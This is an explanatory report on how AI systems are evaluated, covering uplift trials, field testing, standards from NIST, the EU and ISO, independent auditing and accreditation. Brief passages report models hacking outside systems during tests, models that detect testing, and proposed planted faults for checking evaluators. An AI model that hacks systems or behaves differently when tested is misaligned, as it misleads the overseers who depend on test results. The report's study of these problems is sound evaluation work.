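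Written trials also invite a statistical mistake. If 20 people answer 50 questions each, there are 1,000 answers but still only 20 people, some of whom are better at everything. When m answers come from each person and have a correlation of ρ (rho), the answers carry about as much information about the group's average as this many independent ones:

- effective number = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

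With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated all 1,000 as independent would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests partway through the work, apparently after an update that users hadn't chosen. Others worried that people in the internet-only group would secretly use AI, which is far easier to obtain than an experimental drug. Participants also get better at using AI over time, so the same study could give a different result six months later with the same model.

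Some proposed remedies could become common practice without making every study the same. Paskov and colleagues report suggestions for shared libraries of tasks, standard comparison groups for common settings, and guarantees from developers to keep a model version fixed during a trial. One inexpensive idea is to let participants admit at the end of a trial, without penalty, that they broke the rules. In the trial with 153 novices, four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

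Official guidance is still at an early stage, and NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801, its draft about evaluating uplift, until February 22, 2027. Until there is an agreed practice, a study needs to state its comparison group as prominently as its result. Even an "internet only" group is ambiguous because search engines commonly include AI features, which researchers may have blocked, as Hong and colleagues did, or left on to match what real users have.

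### Field testing

Uplift trials give people a task, while field testing lets them use a system roughly as they would in everyday life. Field testing is better suited to finding accidents and annoyances than to measuring misuse. In NIST's ARIA pilot, the meal-planning chatbot had a lower risk score in field testing than with scripted prompts or red teaming.

That low score partly reflects what the testers asked for. Suppose a meal planner makes a dangerous mistake in 30 percent of requests involving a severe food allergy or similar restriction, and in 2 percent of other requests. These numbers are invented:

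| Setting | Requests with severe restrictions | Overall rate of dangerous mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script made up of difficult cases | 100% | 30% |
| Ordinary households | 10% | 4.8% |
| Hospital kitchen | 60% | 18.8% |

Each overall rate is a weighted average, which for the households is 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8 percent. All three figures describe the same chatbot correctly, but a hospital that relied on the household figure would get about four times as many mistakes as it expected. If the evaluator published the rates for the two kinds of request separately, the hospital could calculate its own estimate. That estimate would still be wrong if hospital requests differed in some other way, such as by involving more drug interactions.

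Questionnaires like the one in the ARIA pilot add information that transcripts lack, such as whether users understood the advice or intended to follow it, but they are a poor way to find errors users can't recognise. Someone who doesn't know a sauce contains peanuts may give a dangerous recipe top marks, so specialists also need to read at least some of the conversations. Short tests miss habits that take time to form, such as no longer checking the ingredients after a month of good recipes.

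### Assessments made for one setting

In August 2026, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) proposed a general method for designing such assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages, and Corporate Compliance Insights names the first two as "articulate and organize" and "define and construct". An organisation starts from its own objectives, then decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means.

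The resulting assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts the organisation cares about. For example, a city housing office might want a chatbot to tell tenants which repairs their landlords must make. The office's objective is for tenants to get correct advice and act on it. The Events might be a test of the chatbot on 200 old enquiries and a day when 60 tenants ask it about their own homes. The Tools might be a grading checklist for housing lawyers and a questionnaire for the tenants. The Blocks might cover legal accuracy, whether tenants understood the reply, and whether they took the right next step.

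ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The housing office would learn little from a general legal benchmark if most of its tenants write in Spanish or don't know the legal name for their problem. The article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns from experience that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk.

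But tailoring also lets an organisation choose an easy test. If the housing office's supplier helps set the objectives, the 200 enquiries may not include any from tenants in the most complicated situations. And if a second city reports a 4 percent error rate for its chatbot while the first reports 9 percent, nobody can tell whether the second city bought a better system or tested it on simpler cases.

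### Effects beyond the user

Some effects don't show up in any single conversation. A chatbot that gives every journalist the same three sources could narrow the news even if each answer were accurate. Weidinger and colleagues treat such effects as a separate layer of evaluation, but note that results at one layer can give early warning of problems at another. For example, if a system works worse for some groups of users, those groups may later bear more of its harm.

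The difficulty is finding a comparison, because researchers can't assign one half of society to use AI. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests using gradual product launches. Suppose a benefits chatbot reaches the northern offices of an agency six months before the southern ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 12 to 9 per 1,000 applications in the north and from 11 to 10 in the south. The estimated effect is the change in the north minus the change in the south:

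- (9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2 per 1,000

This works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It fails if the agency launched first where it expected the best results, or if southern applicants used the northern chatbot. The evidence is better when the launch order depends on something unrelated to performance, such as when servers were installed.

Access to data limits who can measure these risks and effects. An outsider can send a chatbot the same job application under different names to look for bias, but the developer can more easily measure the electricity used in training or count how many people return to a companion app every night. Outside evaluators may omit such effects because they lack the data, so an omission isn't evidence that an effect is small.

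### What different assessments can have in common

The housing offices don't need identical tests to make their results easier to compare. They could agree on much of the measurement and leave the content to each city:

| Part | Common to all assessments | Decided locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | What counts as a harmful error, and whether to count replies, conversations or people | Examples from local law and common problems |
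| Sampling | A statement of the population and how the evaluator chose cases from it | Which tenants and enquiries to include |
| Uncertainty | An interval that accounts for the number of people as well as the number of replies | How much certainty the decision requires |
| Reporting | System version, safeguards, comparison group and results for each kind of user | Which results to act on |

With these in place, a reader could see that the city with a 4 percent error rate had left out tenants facing eviction. Error rates for each kind of enquiry would let the other city adjust for the difference, as in the meal-planning example. But if the two cities had no kind of enquiry in common, better reporting would only show that they couldn't be compared.

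A small set of shared tasks could link the cities' assessments. Each city might include the same 30 enquiries among its 200 and keep them secret from suppliers. For two chatbots that both get about 80 percent of them right, each score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a very bad system but not to rank two decent ones. Pooling results from many cities that use the same chatbot wouldn't reduce the error much if the chatbot gave the same answers every time. The cities would need more shared enquiries, which would replace some of the local cases that made the assessment useful.

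## Official guidance and independent checking

For two cities to use the same definition of a harmful error, someone has to write it down, and someone other than the chatbot's supplier has to check that both cities followed it. Government institutes and standards bodies have started writing such definitions. Independent checking is less developed, and in the United States it became less open to the public during 2026.

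### Guidance, codes and standards

The American guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, comes from a NIST unit that has been renamed twice. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it released the draft in January 2026. By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

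The draft divides evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. NIST took comments until March 31 and said it did not plan to publish them, so outsiders may not learn who asked for which change. NIST had apparently not released a final version by July, when an international guide that builds on the draft still linked to the draft.

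That guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is the Network's first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is also voluntary and is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It does not cover agent tests, red teaming, uplift studies, designing new benchmarks or interpreting results.

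Under the guidance, evaluators should define the concept precisely, state what the definition excludes and measure its components separately. They should record the model version, the hosting company, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and keep the full logs, including those from any model used as a judge. They should report a standard error or an interval. The Network warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to measure concepts that software can easily score instead of the one they care about.

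UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods, uncertainty estimates and headline findings that non-specialists can understand as points of agreement. The members and industry did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm.

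The European Union's rules have more force. Its AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the makers of the most capable ones can meet their safety duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A company can comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but it cannot opt out of the Act. The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers a year later.

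Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have two kinds of validity:

- **Internal validity** means that the conclusion is right about what happened in the test. The zero scores that Pythia received because the harness cut off its replies would fail this requirement.
- **External validity** means that the results also hold outside the test.

A test could meet all three requirements and still not measure the concept it is named for. BBQ scores might be correct, repeatable and typical of how a model handles ambiguous stories elsewhere, but still reflect reasoning more than bias. The International Network therefore lists construct validity, whether a test measures its stated concept, separately from external validity.

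Companies that sign the Code must also use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match both likely attackers and expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The formal international standards come from ISO and IEC, which publish technical standards for many industries. Their series on AI testing is numbered 42119. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies an existing software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems and has organisations choose their tests according to the system's risks. A copy costs 159 Swiss francs, while the NIST and Network documents are free.

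Other parts are less advanced:

- Part 3 covers verification and validation. The first draft went back to the ISO committee (2025) in October, and a second reached the ISO approval stage in February 2026. ISO (2026) was still listing it as a draft in August.
- Part 7 covers red teaming, including definitions, attack routes and ways of planning an assessment. ISO registered the project in April 2025.
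- Part 8 covers generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. ISO includes red teaming and the interpretation of results in its scope, two subjects that the Network left out. The project was still at an early stage in mid-2026, and it builds on Part 7, which was also unfinished.

Singapore announced the proposal for Part 8 in April 2026, while hosting a meeting of the ISO/IEC committee with experts from more than 35 countries, including China, which does not belong to the Network. ISO is slower than the ten-member Network, but its standards can reach countries that the Network does not.

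NIST is trying to speed up this process with "zero drafts", texts that it prepares for standards bodies to develop. In 2025, it released an outline of a zero draft on AI testing, which is intended to provide an overall framework that fits with the ISO/IEC standards.

| | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network | EU Code, Appendix 3 | ISO/IEC 42119-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Existing automated benchmarks, mainly of capability | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | AI systems in general |
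| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | A commitment for companies that sign, and one way to comply with the AI Act | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| Status | Draft, January 2026 | Complete, July 2026 | Published July 2025 | Published November 2025 |
| Concept | Define objectives, then select benchmarks | Precise definition, stated exclusions, separate components | Addressed through internal and external validity | Risks determine what to test |
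| Settings | Design for comparability, realism and cost | Record and justify each setting | State-of-the-art elicitation | Test techniques chosen by risk |
| Uncertainty and reporting | Weigh repeated attempts against cost; a separate stage for analysis and reporting | Intervals, full logs and version numbers | Reproducible results | Builds on the 29119 series, which includes test documentation |

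NIST's other recent documents cover narrower subjects: AI 800-3 on NIST's statistical models, the TEVV-Athlon draft that ANSI announced, and the draft on uplift studies.

The four documents in the table govern how to choose, run and describe a test, but they leave the questions, prompt and grading rule to the evaluator. An evaluator could therefore follow all four and still produce a score that isn't comparable with another evaluator's.

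### Testing one model in several places

Joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tasks on the same model and compare their results, shows how much the remaining choices matter. The Network's members ran such tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether its answers stayed faithful to a supplied text.

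The second exercise focused on languages and the third on agents. Institutes worked in different languages, so sites differed in their translations and human graders as well as their staff. If a model did worse in Japanese than in French, the cause could be the model, a poor translation or stricter graders. To separate these causes, every site could also run a common set of tasks in English. A site that also scores low on the common set probably has a problem with its setup or grading.

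Joint tests also show how far apart two scores from different evaluators can be by accident. Suppose four sites test one model on the same questions and get 71, 74, 70 and 77 percent. All these numbers are invented. The average is 73, and the variance between the four scores is:

- ((71 − 73)² + (74 − 73)² + (70 − 73)² + (77 − 73)²) / 3 = 10

Suppose too that when a site repeats its own test, its scores have a variance of 1, or a standard deviation of one point. Differences between the sites then account for the remaining variance of about 9, or a standard deviation of about three points.

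These figures determine how large a lead has to be before it means anything. If one site tests two models, its peculiarities affect both about equally and mostly cancel out. If different sites test them, the peculiarities add to the noise:

- same site: 1.96 × √(1 + 1) = 2.8 points
- different sites: 1.96 × √(10 + 10) = 8.8 points

A five-point lead would therefore be good evidence if one site had tested both models on these questions, but weak evidence if a different site had tested each model. Four sites are too few to estimate the variance between them precisely, but even a rough estimate would be better than ignoring it, as evaluators usually do.

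### NIST's unpublished tests

NIST can avoid differences between sites by grading every model itself. It launched a programme to do this, the AI Technology Evaluation, on July 27, 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers can't train on the test data because NIST doesn't publish them.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program with four phases. The first accepts only a few outside models and tasks while NIST works out its procedures, and later phases add more applications, datasets, methods and models. Participation is voluntary, and individuals and organisations can submit any model that works with NIST's interface.

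NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Adding questions to the same tasks would not solve this. Suppose model A's lead over model B varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five tasks, the standard error of its average lead is at least 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many questions each task contains. With 50 tasks, it could fall to about 1.4 points.

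Unpublished questions can still leak. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers during the test, and the developer could keep a copy. NIST could run the model on its own computers, require developers to delete the questions, or write new ones for each round. Writing new questions is the safest choice, but it makes results harder to compare across rounds unless NIST also reuses some old questions that it trusts are still secret.

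Central testing also makes errors harder to notice. If the one laboratory uses a bad answer key, every score contains the same error, whereas disagreement among four sites would show that something was wrong. To catch such errors, NIST could let a few outside institutes rerun part of each test under confidentiality agreements.

### Who chooses the test and the tester

Governments often lack the staff to build tests alone. DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both useful and dangerous applications, came out of a research agreement between CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private customers. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop, and Scale built the benchmark and ran about 30 models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often answered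 a question even when they had identified a possible dangerous use for it.

This arrangement separates some of the roles. The government picked the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that the government was responsible for analysing the results and making the policy decisions. Scale has kept the data unpublished. But Scale also has business interests in the industry, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. These interests are a good reason for someone else to rerun a sample of the results, though they do not show that the results are biased.

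The choice of test also shapes the conclusion. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a model could give a novice. Measuring that would take a trial with people, but DualChem measures only the models' answers. If the company that builds a test also describes what the test measures, an outside chemist or statistician should check the description.

The conflict of interest is greater when a developer hires its own tester. In September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to work with external auditors, who would check whether the companies' controls worked and whether their models hacked other systems. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*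 (2026). The agreement contains no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

Choosing the evaluator can distort the picture even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has a 70 percent chance of finding. A company that hires one evaluator gets a clean report 30 percent of the time. If it hires three who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is:

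- 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent

The company could then publish only the clean report. Arena's private testing creates the same problem, and the remedy is similar: a public register that lists every evaluation when the company commissions it, before anyone knows the result.

How evaluators are paid matters too. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. An AI evaluation is also harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney emissions. Still, it would be reasonable to try a levy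 on developers to pay for randomly assigned evaluators.

### Competence and accreditation

An evaluator can be independent and still do poor work. The EU Code's safety chapter requires independent external evaluations. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may skip them if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

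Both exemptions depend on unsolved measurement problems. Two models count as similarly safe partly on the basis of comparable benchmark performance, so a difference in harness or elicitation could make a more dangerous model look equivalent. If nobody has defined "qualified", a company can also argue more easily that no qualified evaluator exists.

Other fields use accreditation for this purpose. An accreditation body examines a laboratory and certifies that it is competent to do particular tests, such as measuring lead in water. ISO/IEC 17025, the main standard for testing laboratories, covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows.

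An AI version could give evaluators a model with planted faults, such as a hidden tendency to leak passwords, and count how many they find. This would make "we found nothing" easier to interpret. Suppose 20 percent of systems have a serious fault, and evaluators never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that a fault is still there depends on the share of faults the evaluator catches:

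- evaluator who catches 80 percent: 0.20 × 0.20 / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 4.8 percent
- evaluator who catches 40 percent: 0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80) = 13 percent

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the results would probably overstate the evaluators' skill. An accreditation body would also need to limit each certificate to one kind of work, because an evaluator who is good at grading multiple-choice tests may know nothing about running a laboratory trial.

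### Access is not evidence

A competent evaluator can answer only the questions that their access allows:

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public app | How the product treats ordinary and hostile users | What the model could do without safeguards |
| The model without safeguards | The model's abilities | How well the safeguards protect the product |
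| Full logs, including the model's written reasoning | Visible cheating, refusals and misunderstandings | Anything the model did not write down |
| The model's weights | What happens when someone retrains or modifies it | How the company monitors its users |

What an evaluator finds also depends on time, and two days with full access may reveal less than a month with the public app.

Developers and governments sometimes present a government institute's access to a model as if it were a test result. The public learns almost nothing from being told that an institute tested a model before release, unless it is also told which version the institute tested, how long it spent, which safeguards were in place and what it found. The institute may have found a serious problem, found nothing, or run out of time.

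Officials announced on August 3, 2026 that they had finalised the White House framework for testing AI models, but they did not release the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework is for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. The government then handed over 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

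The government has good reason to keep the hacking tasks secret, but it could still disclose the general method, the types of system covered, how it calculates uncertainty and how many models it has tested.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

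Neither side can test its view without the reports. If CAISSI published its methods and results, outsiders could look for signs of political pressure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the scores. When it publishes only its conclusion, or nothing, they have to judge the institution instead of the evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. One way to act on this would be a clearinghouse that collects test plans, settings, scores and logs from many evaluators, publishes what is safe to release and gives vetted researchers access to the rest. It could also record which planned evaluations never produced a report.

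A clearinghouse can't fix bad evidence, and it would become a target for hackers if it held dangerous material. Whoever ran it would also decide which researchers to trust, so the clearinghouse would need rules for appeals and a budget that no single company or official could cut.

Jake Taylor, who established the American centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public, standardised testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks. Taylor was writing after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems during tests. Formal checks can show that a mathematical proof or a piece of code satisfies a precise specification. They are much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful, because no one has a complete specification of good advice.

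### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

In their 2025 paper on evaluation science, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues draw three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Measurements should be relevant to performance in real use, testers should keep refining them, and evaluation needs lasting institutions and norms.

Car crash tests illustrate all three. ABC News notes that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Insurers also pay for a private tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They benefit when fewer people get hurt, so the institute has a reason to find unsafe cars.

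The institute has had to revise its tests. In 2012 it began crashing cars with only a small part of the front hitting the barrier, and it rated just three of the first 11 models good or acceptable. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, some mainly on the driver's side, the side the institute tested, so it later added a test for the passenger's side. Manufacturers had designed for the test, as AI developers do, but people who crashed that way were still safer because the test resembled real accidents.

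Testing does not have to be third-party to be useful, as drug trials show. A drug company usually pays for the trials of its own drug, but the results count as evidence because regulators can examine the trial plan and detailed data and inspect the sites. The equivalent for AI developers would be to write test plans in advance, share item-level results and allow inspectors to visit.

Aviation shows the risk of delegating too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the agency's oversight of Boeing. A regulator with a small technical staff may not be able to tell when a company's own engineers are wrong, and CAISI's technical staff is also small.

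The comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- **AI products change.** A pill keeps its composition, but a company can update a hosted model overnight. An approval would have to apply to a particular version, with a rule for which updates require new tests.
- **General-purpose models have no fixed use.** Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The same chatbot may plan meals, write code and discuss a user's divorce.
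- **The units are weaker.** Engineers can measure the force on a dummy's chest and relate it to injuries, whereas benchmark scores have no definite unit.
- **AI moves faster.** A drug can stay on the market for decades after a long trial, while the biology trial with 153 novices was soon out of date.

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and regulators deal with this partly by collecting reports of harm after approval. Other products can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and evaluators could similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use.

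AI evaluators have one advantage over crash testers, who destroy a car in each test. An evaluator can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, as long as the developer keeps that version available.

### Whether standards would come too early

A standard can do harm if it makes a weak method permanent. In early 2024, a committee choosing a required benchmark would probably have picked MMLU. Two years later, leading developers were leaving it out of their reports. Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic text, shows that even an informal standard can be hard to replace once other research depends on it.

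Requiring a test also gives developers a strong incentive to train for it. If a government accepted only one set of 500 questions, scores on those questions would rise faster than the ability they were supposed to measure.

Supporters of standards can reply that a standard need not name a test. It can require evaluators to define the concept they are measuring, keep tuning questions separate from test questions, disclose the settings and report an interval, while the test questions change every year. Software engineers already manage such changes with version numbers, and the International Network recommends the same for evaluations. In a label such as v1.0.0, the first number changes for a significant design change, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix.

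The reply is convincing for much of the procedure. Reporting which evaluation harness was used would have been as useful for LLaMA's MMLU scores in 2023 as it is for an agent's scores now, and reporting the denominator of a hallucination rate doesn't commit anyone to a particular test. Such rules seem unlikely to entrench a bad method.

But procedures go out of date too. A checklist from early 2023 would have included temperature but probably not reasoning effort, which now matters a great deal. Evaluators can add a line to a checklist quickly, while a formal standard may take years to change. The problem is worse when a law or contract cites a specific edition, because that edition continues to apply until someone amends the reference. New versions also create work, because evaluators have to run the old and new versions on the same systems to link their scores.

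Evaluators could begin with firm rules for recording and reporting, areas where members of the International Network already largely agree. Provisional guidance with an expiry date is safer for agents, whole systems and models that detect when they are being tested, because the methods for evaluating them are still changing.

The EU Code deals with change differently, by requiring "state of the art" elicitation without fixing a method. The requirement rises as the field improves, without amendments to the text. However, a developer and a regulator can disagree about what counts as state of the art, and a small evaluator may not know whether its methods qualify. Regular public examples of acceptable and unacceptable elicitation would make the phrase easier to apply.
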